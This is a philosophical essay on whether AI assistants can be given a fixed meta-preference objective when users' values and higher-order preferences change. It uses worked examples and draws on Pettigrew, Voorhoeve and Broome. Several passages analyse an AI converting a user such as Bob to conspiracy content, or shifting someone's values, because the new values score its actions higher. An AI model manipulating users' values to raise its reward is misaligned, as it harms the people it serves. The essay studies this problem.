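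The weaknesses of eight objectives don't prove that every objective is bad. All eight evaluate steps using some selection of the person's values, and none takes into account how she came to hold those values, except by comparison with a world without the AI. A richer φ could. The φ that gives full weight to current wishes unless the assistant pushed the person into them would have the assistant leave Bob alone and still let Alice change her mind about fast food. But it would need a definition of pushing, and that definition would also have to suit the AI personal trainer, whose nudges many people would welcome even though the example has the same numbers as Bob's.

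### Hedging between the candidates

A defender of φ can admit that each candidate has flaws but deny that anyone has to pick one, because the AI in the game with φ can hedge between them.

Bob seems to benefit at first. Suppose the AI gives even odds to a φ that scores everything by his initial values and a φ that scores each step by his values at that step. Always showing him the content has an expected score of (−500 + 300)/2 = −100, while doing nothing has 50. Compared with doing nothing, converting him would lower the score by 550 points under the first φ and raise it by only 250 under the second, so the AI leaves him alone.

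Now multiply every reward under the real-time φ by ten.

| | AI always shows the content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-values φ | −500 | 50 |
| Real-time φ | 300 | 50 |
| Expected score at even odds | −100 | 50 |
| Real-time φ, multiplied by ten | 3,000 | 500 |
| New expected score at even odds | 1,250 | 275 |

The AI now converts Bob. Yet an AI certain of the real-time φ would behave the same before and after the multiplication, because multiplying doesn't change how it ranks policies. The factor of ten matters only when the AI has to weigh one φ against another. With the original numbers, the AI converts Bob if it gives the initial-values φ a probability below about 31%, and with the new ones, it converts him if that probability is below 82%.

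*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes the same problem for an AI that is unsure which moral theory is right. The obvious method is to add up the theories' reward functions, weighting each by how much the AI believes that theory. If one theory's rewards are measured in "utils" and the other's in "micro-utils", this method gives the second theory far too much weight.

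This can happen to Bob too, even though both candidates add up the same four numbers. The real-time φ adds natural Bob's scores to influenced Bob's, and nothing guarantees that the two mean the same thing by 100. Suppose influenced Bob expresses the same preference more strongly and rates the content at 180 instead. The real-time total for conversion is then −100 + 4 × 180 = 620. At even odds the expected score is (−500 + 620)/2 = 60, which beats doing nothing, so the AI converts him.

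Natural Bob could object more strongly. If he rated the content at −400, real-time reward would no longer favor conversion, because −400 + 4 × 100 = 0. But if influenced Bob then doubled his rating to 200, conversion would score 400 and be favored again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never ends, because each Bob can always give a more extreme rating.

They also describe a case in which the two selves agree and real-time reward overrules them both. A person starts with values v and acquires values v′ whenever the AI influences them:

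| | AI does nothing | AI influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Score by v | 5 | 0 |
| Score by v′ | 25 | 20 |

Doing nothing is the AI's better action under both sets of values, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Over five steps, doing nothing earns a real-time total of 25. Influencing the person four times and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, because every score is higher under v′. If the scores under v′ were 5 and 0 instead of 25 and 20, they would express the same preference equally strongly, but the AI would have no reason to influence anyone. Adding 20 to every score doesn't change the best policy when the values are fixed, but it does here because the AI can choose which values are used to score its actions.

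Observing the person's choices doesn't remove the difficulty either. In the noisily rational model, choices depend on β times Q. Rewards that are ten times larger predict exactly the same behavior if β is ten times smaller, so the designer has to fix either β or the scale of the rewards by assumption.

Ordinary assistance games have this problem too. In the dinner example, someone decided that the better dish was worth 1 under both "health" and "taste". But those two hypotheses concerned the same meal and had similar stakes. The candidates for φ differ in which of a person's selves should judge, and comparing their scales partly decides how much each self counts.

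### Attempts to find a common scale

One remedy is to rescale every candidate by the same rule before combining them. The min-max rule gives each candidate's worst available plan a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. Multiplying all of a candidate's rewards by ten then doesn't change its scores.

The rule's choice still depends on which plans the AI considers. Suppose the AI assigns 40% probability to the initial-values φ and 60% to the real-time φ, and considers only two plans for Bob. Always showing the content scores 0 under the first φ and 1 under the second, for an expected score of 0.6. Doing nothing scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second, for an expected score of 0.4, so the AI shows Bob the content and converts him.

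But with two actions and five steps there are 32 possible plans. The worst under the real-time φ is to alternate, starting with the content, so that Bob always dislikes what he gets, which scores −500. On a scale from −500 to 300, the score for doing nothing rises from 0 to (50 + 500)/800, or about 0.69. Its expected score rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.69, or 0.81, while always showing the content stays at 0.6. The AI now leaves Bob alone, because the scale includes 30 extra plans that it would never follow.

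No formula will avoid this entirely. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents joint work with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, compares five ways of rescaling and finds none clearly superior in every respect. It notes that any method that respects unanimous preferences without making one candidate a dictator will sometimes respond to irrelevant options. Under any such method, a candidate can also sometimes gain by misstating its preferences, much as the two Bobs could.

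Experts disagree about which flaw to accept. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that every candidate's scores should have the same variance because this best captures the idea of an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that the variance rule can treat a situation differently when an irrelevant detail, such as a proposal's ink color, splits it in two. The min-max rule avoids this problem but lets the worst conceivable outcome influence the scale even if nobody would ever choose it.

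Ecoffet and Lehman tried two methods on simple simulated dilemmas. The first gives each theory an equal number of votes to distribute across the AI's actions over time. This removes the question of units, but a theory may use as many votes on a trivial matter as on a grave one, and an action that no theory ranks first can't win, even if it would be a good compromise. The second method divides each theory's expected scores by how much they typically vary between actions. It handles compromises and high stakes better, though in their experiments irrelevant options changed its results more easily.

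A commenter on the forum post suggests the more practical standard of making a dollar worth the same under every candidate. One could ask Bob what he would pay to avoid a conspiracy video, or to see one. But as the commenter admits, this gives strange results for a candidate under which money hardly matters. It also doesn't settle which version of Bob should name the price.

Dropping probabilities doesn't help. Under minimax regret, the AI chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing falls short by 250 if the real-time φ is right, and converting Bob falls short by 550 if the initial-values φ is right, so the AI does nothing. The multiplication by ten raises the first shortfall to 2,500, and the AI then converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues considered adding this rule to their objectives but expected it to fail because it too requires comparing scores across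 different selves.

### What a visible choice is worth

Carroll and colleagues see some merit in the repair's direction, since they suggest scoring changes of values. Bob's −100 may combine his dislike of the content with an objection to what it would do to him. A reward that also scores the change from v_t to v_{t+1} could separate the two and subtract a penalty c if the AI converts him. With the other numbers unchanged, the real-time total for conversion becomes 300 − c, so the AI leaves him alone if c is above 250.

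This improves what the model can express. Bob might accept a change of mind that came from a friend's argument but reject the same change if a recommendation system had engineered it, and a separate c could record the difference. But someone still has to decide who sets c. Under real-time reward, natural Bob sets it, because he holds his natural values when the AI first acts. Under final reward, the choice falls to converted Bob, who may be grateful for the change and give it a bonus.

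*Constructive Alignment* handles such choices by writing them down as limits with explicit tolerances. One limit concerns how much conflict the AI may allow between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values over a whole trajectory. Another, called reflective endorsement, requires

D(ξ; v_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person would be with the history ξ, judged by her final values v_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate. By this test alone, converting Bob is perfectly acceptable. At the end he has influenced values, they give his history the highest possible score, and D is zero. Doing nothing passes as well. The framework is also meant to include limits on manipulation, which might rule the conversion out, but then the outcome for Bob depends on how the designer measures manipulation and how much of it ε allows.

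Still, an explicit choice is better than a hidden one. According to Carroll and colleagues, such choices are already implicit in existing systems. A recommendation system that learns to maximize clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, since users click according to their values at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers can resemble final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. An engineer who had to write "final values decide everything" into the specification of φ might reconsider. Reviewers could also test that specification on the cases of Bob, Derek and Taylor before anyone used the system.

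Unlike visibility alone, the repair lets the person's own behavior affect the outcome. In the earlier example, Alice's first request raised the probability of a φ that protects her lasting concern for health from 50% to about 86%. If Bob gave equally strong evidence for the initial-values φ, it would protect him even after the multiplication by ten, because the AI would then need a probability of only 82% to leave his values alone. With a factor of 14, the AI would convert him anyway. Evidence can shift the choice from the designer to the person, but how far depends on a scale the designer has set.

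Carroll and colleagues hope that AI assistants can make acceptable trade-offs even if no objective is ever the correct one. They note that people often help friends whose values are changing, and do so acceptably, without any theory of which self's values should prevail. On that view, a designer could still use φ, but would have to defend its contents as a judgment about how to treat people rather than present them simply as something the AI had discovered.

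## The case that no preference stays fixed at the higher level

A designer who accepted everything in the previous section could still choose a φ openly, defend it and build the assistant. Another group of critics, mostly philosophers of rational choice, would object that nothing about the person stays constant for φ to describe. They agree that people have meta-preferences, but argue that these change too, often together with the preferences they are about.

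Meta-preferences are a familiar idea. Frankfurt (2005) describes how people can observe their own feelings from a distance and then want to stay as they are or to be different. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and sees no point in joking with friends. But he would like to value seriousness a little less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. A φ for Giang would rank the histories in which this happens above those in which it doesn't. But if Gail's company also changes which values he would like to have, it is unclear which ranking φ should contain.

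### When both levels change together

Pettigrew examines the proposal that people should settle such choices by their higher-order preferences. He calls it the Utility of Utility Solution and finds something close to it in the work of the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. First-order utilities measure how much a person values different ways the world might be, and second-order utilities measure how much she values having those first-order utilities. In one version of the proposal, she adds up all the first-order utilities she could have, weighting each by how much she would like to have it:

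score(a) = Σ_i W(U_i) U_i(a).

U_i is one possible set of first-order utilities and W(U_i) is the second-order utility of having it.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. By her present values, adopting is worth 2 and remaining childless is worth 6. By the values she would have as a parent, adopting is worth 8 and remaining childless is worth 3. She would prefer to have a parent's values, so the weight W is 1 for her present values and 3 for a parent's. Adopting scores 1 × 2 + 3 × 8 = 26 and remaining childless scores 1 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 15, so she should adopt.

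A second person has the same first-order utilities but is happy with the values she has now, so her W is 3 for her present values and 1 for a parent's. If she adopts, she will be just as happy with her new values, and the two weights will swap.

| | Adopting | Remaining childless |
|---|---|---|
| By her second-order utilities now | 14 | 21 |
| By her second-order utilities after adopting | 26 | 15 |

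The rule now gives opposite answers before and after the adoption. This is Pettigrew's first objection, that second-order utilities often change along with first-order ones, and the original conflict then reappears one level higher. Third-order utilities might settle it, but they can change too, and the regress may never end.

His second objection is that higher-order preferences have no special authority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C can become consistent by giving up either opinion. Similarly, someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he enjoyed Handel could try to change his taste or drop the wish. Pettigrew grants that reflection may expose irrational preferences, such as circular ones. But he doubts that reflection can be said to improve values that are already rational, because the old and new values may imply different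 standards of improvement.

This second objection is weaker against φ than against the proposal Pettigrew has in mind. Because φ ranks whole histories, it can count both the pleasure of reality television and the wish to be rid of it, and the wish need not outweigh the pleasure. The first objection applies in full, since φ can't settle the second person's choice if φ changes when she adopts.

### An artist who might become a banker

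In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve finds the same difficulty in theories that equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her preferences. He distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's preferences stay the same, from extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and the preferences she has in it. φ is an extended preference applied to a whole history.

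Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences are central to human life. Someone committed to ending world poverty also wants to go on caring about it, and a loving partner takes steps to stay in love. A person who didn't mind which values he had would have no such commitments and would play no part in shaping who he became.

His main example is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. The artist rates each combination of a life and a set of preferences from 0, the worst he can imagine, to 1, the best. He rates his present life at 0.8 and being a successful banker with a banker's preferences at only 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is better than any other, however successful. But if he became that banker, he would rate the same banker's life at 1.

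If we judge each life by the preferences the artist has while living it, becoming a banker counts as an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. Helping him become a banker is then worth more to him than helping him remain an artist, simply because a banker's preferences are easier to satisfy. This standard neglects his interest in deciding what to care about. Judging both lives by the preferences he has now, as an artist, protects that interest, but it applies an artist's standards to a man who no longer accepts them.

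Averaging preferences over time has both faults. Suppose someone spends 30 years as an artist and then 10 as a banker, and each set of preferences counts in proportion to how long he held it. Evening classes in art appreciation would then improve the banker's welfare even if he saw no value in them.

Voorhoeve designs the example to rule out two obvious replies. Nobody manipulates or coerces the artist, so a φ that penalizes pushing someone into new values assigns no penalty here. The preferences are also the ones the man would have after calm, fully informed, ideal deliberation, so neither the artist nor the banker is making a mistake.

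He also describes a case that causes no trouble. A woman who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by that day she prefers steak. Her limited preferences have changed but her extended preferences haven't, so the amount of pleasure is still the right standard for both dinners. A constant φ would work for her. Whether it would work for Alice depends on whether the changes in her life are more like this woman's or the artist's.

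### Adding another level

A defender of the repair could treat a changing φ in the way the repair treats v. Write φ_t for Alice's meta-preference at time t, make its trajectory part of the history, and put a new fixed parameter ψ above it:

U_ψ(s_0, …, s_T; v_0, …, v_T; φ_0, …, φ_T; a_0, …, a_T), with ψ fixed.

If ψ can change as well, the defender can add another parameter above that. To write this in general, let m¹ be the whole trajectory of her first-order values, m² that of her meta-preferences, and so on up to mⁿ. With s and a as the sequences of states and actions, the objective is

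U(s, m¹, …, mⁿ, a; mⁿ⁺¹), with mⁿ⁺¹ fixed.

The mathematics works for any number of levels, and Carroll and colleagues' theorem still applies when the history has more entries. But the top level is constant only because the game is defined that way. Evidence that meta-preferences change is a reason to add a third level, but not to think that level stays fixed. An infinite number of levels would not help either, since every level could change and none would supply a fixed score.

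People also have only a few levels of preference. Pettigrew's example of a third-order preference is a man who wishes he liked Handel more than a television talent show, and who hates himself for the snobbery of that wish. Pettigrew finds anything higher a little far-fetched. If Alice has no fourth-order preferences, whoever built the assistant has made up the fixed parameter at that level, and it describes nothing about her.

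The defender can reply that every model holds something constant, which matters only if it changes much while the model is in use. That is reasonable for an assistant that someone uses for a few months, but over longer periods the error can be serious. Alice's request to refuse her unhealthy food raised the assistant's belief in a protective φ from 50% to about 86%. Suppose that a few years later she decides that nobody should supervise what other people eat, and tells the assistant never to refuse her again. If this request has probability 0.1 under the protective φ and 0.6 under the φ that defers to her current wishes, the assistant's belief returns to 50%. It would also end at 50% if the requests had come in the opposite order. Alice has reached a firm new view, but the assistant treats her two requests as conflicting evidence about a view she has held all along, as it did with her choices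 of salads and burgers when θ was constant.

If the assistant instead allowed for φ changing and served whichever φ Alice held at the end, its own actions could affect its goal. The proof that it cannot rig its learning assumes that φ is settled before the first move, so the proof would not apply to this version.

### Where the tower might stop

The simplest place to stop is the meta-preference the person holds at the start. This works well for temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who, at 1:00, would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer to stay off it, and least wants to spend thirty minutes there. Once she has logged on, she wants the thirty minutes. By 1:31 she is back to her original ranking. Few people would object to an app that logs her off at 1:05, since it overrides a preference she disowns both before and after.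 Alice's craving for fast food may be like this.

Lasting changes pose a problem for a standard fixed at the start. If the artist has become a banker, that standard counts an offer to turn him back into an artist as a benefit, though he now thinks it would make him worse off. Carroll and colleagues found the same lock-in with initial reward, and here it occurs at the level of meta-preferences. Pettigrew objects in similar terms to resolute choice, the theory that a person should adopt whatever plan best satisfies her present preferences and then follow it exactly. Once she had a plan for her whole life, she could never rationally act on a new preference, and he sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. The start is also an odd moment for an assistant to privilege, because it may just be the day Alice installed the software.

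Another candidate is whatever level the person wholeheartedly endorses. In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt argued that having second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should move one to act, makes someone a person. An addict may want a drug but also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt saw that the series of higher and higher desires could go on forever, but thought a person could end it without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one of her desires, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question about them.

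Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, in which case she would be a wanton with respect to those desires. Calling a commitment decisive just means refusing to consider desires of a still higher order, which Watson considers arbitrary.

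Frankfurt later developed his answer to the regress with the example of someone who checks a sum repeatedly, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* summarizes. She eventually settles on a result. She could keep checking, but stopping isn't arbitrary because she is confident that she would get the same result. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but thinks they still fail to explain what makes someone a person.

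Even if Frankfurt is right about how the regress ends, it doesn't follow that φ is fixed. Alice could wholeheartedly endorse one way of living at 30 and another at 50, whereas the correct answer to a sum doesn't change. Frankfurt's theory is meant to identify the desires that are truly hers at a given time, but φ has to be hers throughout.

Watson's alternative has the same limitation. He defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good life. She can reject some of these values only from the standpoint of others, so she can't reject them all at once. But over the years she might replace them one by one until none of the original ones remained.

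The last candidate is an idealized self, such as Alice with full information and unlimited time to think. Carroll and colleagues doubted that anyone could find out what this Alice would want. In Voorhoeve's example, the artist and the banker still disagree after ideal deliberation, so Alice may also have more than one idealized self. Idealization produces a constant φ only if it leads to the same result from every set of values she might start with.

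That could happen if some values were objectively correct. Pettigrew discusses such a view, which he calls the One True Utility Solution. It holds that apparent changes in a person's values are really changes in her beliefs about what is valuable. A mother who says that holding her baby taught her the importance of family would literally have learned it. Pettigrew rejects the view as implausibly strong. It would give the assistant a fixed target, the truth about value, but Alice's preferences would be only fallible evidence of that truth. An assistant that thought it knew better could overrule them at any level.

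### Becoming someone one cannot yet imagine

Stopping at any of these levels requires Alice to be able to rank the histories. L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, argues that people sometimes can't do this. She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends have all done it. The friends say that they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. The person deciding can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and her friends' advice now reflects the preferences of vampires.

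*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) describes the two features that together make an experience transformative in Paul's sense. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what a new kind of experience is like, which she couldn't have known beforehand. Tasting durian, a fruit with a unique flavor, does this. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a core part of who she is, such as her values, as a divorce might. The main example of an experience with both features in *Transformative Choice* (Paul, 2015) is becoming a parent.

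This is a problem for the game with φ, which assumes Alice knows φ at the start. If Paul is right, Alice can't yet say how good some histories would be, including the ones that would change her most. Pettigrew replies that she can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. She can use statistics and other people's testimony to estimate how likely she is to end up with each possible set of utilities, and then average over them. Paul agrees that testimony is evidence, but thinks it is incomplete and that Alice must still decide how much of it applies to her. If she relied only on how people in general respond, she would no longer be choosing from her own point of view.

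Paul proposes choosing based on whether one wants to discover who one will become. The would-be vampire only has to ask whether she wants to find out what her new life would be like, without predicting whether she will enjoy it.

But this curiosity is itself a preference about which values to have, so φ is supposed to contain it. It favors histories in which a person learns something from a change in her values, whatever they change into. Suppose φ judges Bob's five steps by his initial values and adds a bonus d if he finds out what it is like to be a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the content once and then leaving him alone scores −100 + 4 × 10 + d, or d − 60. Doing nothing scores 50. If d is above 110, converting him at least briefly scores higher than doing nothing. Bob may really be that curious, but curiosity alone doesn't distinguish a transformation that would enrich his life from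 one that would damage it. It can also fade. Someone who longs to become a new person at 20 may want to stay the same after doing it once or twice.

The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who deliberately work toward values they don't yet have. They act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which they can't fully grasp at the time. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) illustrates the idea with a student who signs up for a music appreciation class. She must already care a little about classical music, or she wouldn't have enrolled. But she doesn't yet understand what is valuable about it, and she is taking the class to find out.

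The student resembles the music lover in Stigler and Becker's model, except that their listener has always wanted musical appreciation and gets better at producing it, while the student is still learning to want it. She has a meta-preference for loving music more, but she may not know enough to say which of several ways of loving it would count as success.

A defender could say that the student's φ is complete and that she is gradually discovering it, like a child finding out whether she likes tea. That works if her ranking existed before the class began. But if the class helps create the ranking, a different teacher might have given her a different one. An assistant that recommended a teacher would then be influencing φ, which the game rules out by definition.

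### How much people change

These arguments show that meta-preferences can change, but not how often they do. The best-known evidence on how people view change in themselves concerns personality, values and tastes. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported.

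In a smaller experiment, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

Some of the gap in the surveys could come from people exaggerating how much they had changed in the past. The questions also didn't ask which values people would like to have, so the study doesn't measure the stability of φ. But it does give a reason to be cautious about measuring that stability by asking people. If Alice says that her present view of how she should develop will last, she may be making the same mistake people make about their values and favorite bands.

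Other evidence is more favorable to φ. Reuter and Messerli (2018) asked people how much weight a decision about having a child should give to considerations such as a partner's wishes or what being a parent would feel like. Parents and people without children gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that some standards for making large decisions survive even parenthood. But the study compared different people, so it can't show that any individual's standards stayed the same. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) also object that respondents may have given little weight to the experience of parenthood because it is hard to evaluate.

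Most parents also seem content with their choice. Geißler and Laude (2016) found that about a fifth regret having become parents. A defender of φ might take this as a sign that most parents had wanted their values to change this way all along. But we would expect the same if Pettigrew's first objection is right, because people whose meta-preferences changed along with their values would be just as content. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people, before and after they became parents, what they value and what they would like to value.

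### Dividing the decision between selves

Pettigrew's own solution gives up the search for a level with final authority. He treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as members of a group and gives each of them a share in the decision:

U_G(a) = Σ_i α_i U_i(a),

where U_i is the utility function of self i and the weights α_i add up to 1.

One of his examples is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work in conservation. By her present values, conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people often absorb the values of their workplace, and if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more. The job would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her and always will be if she chooses it, while police work is worth 4 by her present values and 8 by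 her later ones. If her present self has weight α and her later self has the rest, police work is worth

4α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 4α.

This is more than 7 only if α is below 1/4.

The weighted average is also an objective over histories, so a defender of φ might try to adopt it and treat the weights as part of φ. Whether this works depends on how Aneri sets the weights. If the self making the decision gets extra weight, the average changes each time a new self takes over, and no constant φ can match it. If all her selves always count equally, the average could stay the same throughout her life. But it would then be constant because of a principle of fairness between selves, which Aneri may never have held.

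The method still has to compare utilities between selves, which was already a problem for the two versions of Bob. Pettigrew also concedes that its advice can depend on how finely one describes the possible outcomes. He proposes using a description detailed enough to include everything any of the person's selves would ever care about.

Pettigrew measures utilities by asking what gamble a person would accept in place of a sure outcome. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the outcome's utility is three-quarters of the way up the scale. Randell argues that this method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable, as it is in mountaineering and perhaps in many life-changing decisions. The artist's 0.8 comes from the same kind of gamble, so the objection would also apply to a φ whose numbers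 were measured this way.

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods rather than by preferences. The list would contain goods that people with very different values can recognize, such as health, leisure, friendship and success in one's main projects. It would also include the conditions that allow people to keep or develop the values they want to have. Its obvious weakness is that it gives each item the same importance in everyone's life, however much they value it themselves. Voorhoeve replies that once extended preferences can change, no measure based on preferences can fully respect a person's own view of her welfare either.

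## Whether the parameter describes a preference the person has

A φ could stay constant for Alice's whole life without describing anything she wants, because someone who knew all her choices could write down a function that makes every one of them optimal. An assistant that acts on φ for Alice's sake needs a faithful φ, meaning one that contains a ranking she actually holds.

### Any behavior fits some φ

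Without restrictions on φ, a suitable function always exists. Suppose Alice follows a policy π that picks one action for every situation she could face, given everything that has happened so far. Now define

U_π(ξ) = the number of steps in ξ at which Alice does what π prescribes.

Over 100 steps, following π scores the maximum of 100, and each departure from π loses a point, so π is optimal whatever it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a version that depends only on the current state and action. Their reward R_π(s, a) is 1 if a is the action π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point about a creature that only twitches. It too maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly those twitches.

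U_π gives Alice a point for asking the assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and another for asking it to order some. A function built the same way would also have fit if she had made the requests in the opposite order. U_π is also useless for choosing the assistant's actions, because every possible assistant is optimal under it. Whether the assistant orders the burger or refuses, Alice responds as π prescribes and the score is still 100.

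A reward function is informative to the extent that it rules something out, and functions over whole histories rule out very little. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) considers an environment with two states and two actions, in which the action determines the next state and each state is equally likely at the start. There are four deterministic policies, which can be ranked from worst to best without ties in 24 ways. Ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, can produce only 12 of these rankings, while functions over whole histories can produce all 24. One policy produces only histories that other policies also produce, so we score those histories first. Each of the other three policies produces at least one history that no other policy does, and we can adjust that history's score to move the policy anywhere in the ranking.

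Stuart Armstrong uses hunger to show that calling a reward fixed can mean very little. We could describe a person as wanting food when she is hungry and not when she is full, which looks like two alternating preferences, or as disliking hunger, which looks like one preference that never changes. Both descriptions imply the same behavior, and Armstrong concludes that we can't distinguish rewards that are compounds of several preferences from rewards that aren't.

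In the hunger example, we could still distinguish the descriptions by offering the person a pill that removes hunger. Someone who only dislikes hunger should be just as happy with the pill as with dinner, while someone who wants food when she is hungry may still want dinner. But the descriptions differ here only because each is short and implies something about how she would respond to the pill, whereas U_π would fit either response.

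### Causes of preference and objects of preference

A formula can also seem to contain a preference that nobody has. The philosopher Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, traces this to a confusion between what a person has preferences about and what gives her those preferences. Suppose her preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

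The older she gets, the more comfort matters to her. Comfort and excitement are objects of her preferences, and her age is a cause of them. Give her 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, U is 3.85 when she is 40 and 3.93 when she is 60, so it might seem that she prefers being older. But we can divide U by t/100 to get

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, V ranks every combination of comfort and excitement as U does. It represents the same preferences, with the same cause. Yet V falls from 9.63 to 6.55 over those 20 years. We can't tell from either function whether she likes getting older.

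In general, write U(x; k) for preferences about x that have the cause k. (Broome's own symbol for the cause is φ, which has a different meaning here.) Another function V represents the same preferences and the same causation whenever

V(x; k) = f(U(x; k), k),

where f increases with its first argument. Because f can also depend on k, we can stretch the scores by one amount for a person of 40 and by another for a person of 60. Comparing scores across different values of k is therefore meaningless, and Broome insists on respecting the semicolon that separates k from x.

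The mistake is harder to spot when the same thing is both a cause and an object. Suppose comfort is addictive, so that the weight on comfort is c/100, where c is the amount she currently has. Someone living with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement prefers that to the reverse. Someone living with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement prefers what she has too. To find out which life is better overall, it is tempting to score each life by the preferences that go with it:

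W(c, e) = (c/100) log c + (1 − c/100) log e.

By this formula the two lives tie at 3.93. But if we start from V instead, the same step gives

W′(c, e) = log c + (100/c − 1) log e,

and now the life with less comfort wins by 9.83 to 6.55. Both formulas come from the same preferences, so they can't both be right about which life is better. Broome's view is that neither has any claim to be.

He finds this mistake in a model of addiction that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1978. In Broome's simplified version, a woman drinks whisky w₁ today, and tomorrow she has preferences about that day's whisky w₂ and bread b₂:

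U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂.

Drinking more today makes whisky matter more to her tomorrow. Yaari assumed that a change that raises one of her utility functions and lowers none of them is good for her. If w₂ is 2 and b₂ is 4, doubling today's whisky from 1 to 2 raises U₂ from 6 to 8. But w₂ + b₂/w₁ represents the same preferences, and the same change lowers it from 6 to 4. She may not care tomorrow how much she drank today. According to Broome, Yaari evidently knew of the problem and avoided it in a later paper.

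Real-time reward, the objective that scores each step by the values held at that step, has the same structure as W. In Bob's case, v_t determines how he scores what the AI shows him. Because v_t is also part of the history, the total looks like a ranking of the values he might have. But his preferences under each set of values fix only the order of his scores and the ratios of the gaps between them, not how those scores compare with his scores under the other set. This is why rescaling his ratings under one set can change whether converting him gives a higher total, as it did earlier.

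### Which versions of φ Broome's argument affects

The other argument Broome criticizes comes closer to φ. It concerns extended preferences. Voorhoeve applied these to one person's possible lives, but they can also cover living as someone else, with that person's tastes and values. The economist John Harsanyi argued that everyone must ultimately have the same extended preferences. If two people's preferences differ, something caused the difference. Serge-Christophe Kolm, another economist, proposed treating that cause as part of what they are ranking. Once we do this for every cause, he thought, nothing is left to make their rankings differ.

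This looks very like the repair with φ, which makes the changing v_t part of the history. Broome replies that a person's thinking about a cause doesn't stop it from affecting her. His example is the choice between being an academic and being a financial adviser, each with the values that suit that life. He prefers to be an academic, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He values knowledge in this way now, though he knows he wouldn't as a financial adviser. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference between the same two lives.

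The argument shows that adding up the scores of a person's successive selves is not enough to make the total her higher-order preference. It also refutes the claim that φ must be constant because everything that could change it is already part of the history. Whatever gave Alice her present φ continues to act on her and may later give her a different one.

Broome's argument doesn't defeat a φ that ranks lives containing different values. He allows that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference, and his preference for the academic's life is a ranking of that kind. The formula for U_φ puts the value trajectory before the semicolon and φ after it, which is legitimate if Alice really has a view about which trajectory is better. She might even think that her life should be scored, step by step, by whatever she values at the time. But then the relative size of the scores has to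 come from her own comparisons between the trajectories, not from what is convenient for the designer.

Harsanyi's second argument doesn't rely on causes. If Broome took on every characteristic of a financial adviser, nothing of his own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for him as it is for the adviser. Everyone who compares the two lives is then considering the same question, and rational, well-informed people should give the same answer. Alice's earlier and later selves could then disagree about a history only if one of them was mistaken. Broome accepts that everyone is considering the same question, but not that it always has one answer. Lives contain different kinds of goods, and he doubts that an objective scale ranks every quantity of one against every quantity of another. On his view, he and the adviser can weigh knowledge against wealth differently without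 either being mistaken.

### Looking for what stays the same

A defender could try to name the thing that Alice has valued all along. Pettigrew calls this approach the Unchanging Utility Solution, and Stigler and Becker's model of stable tastes also follows it. He thinks it sometimes works. In his example, a friend offers on Monday to deliver ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays. He should ask for the chocolate, because he values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the flavor that produces it changes.

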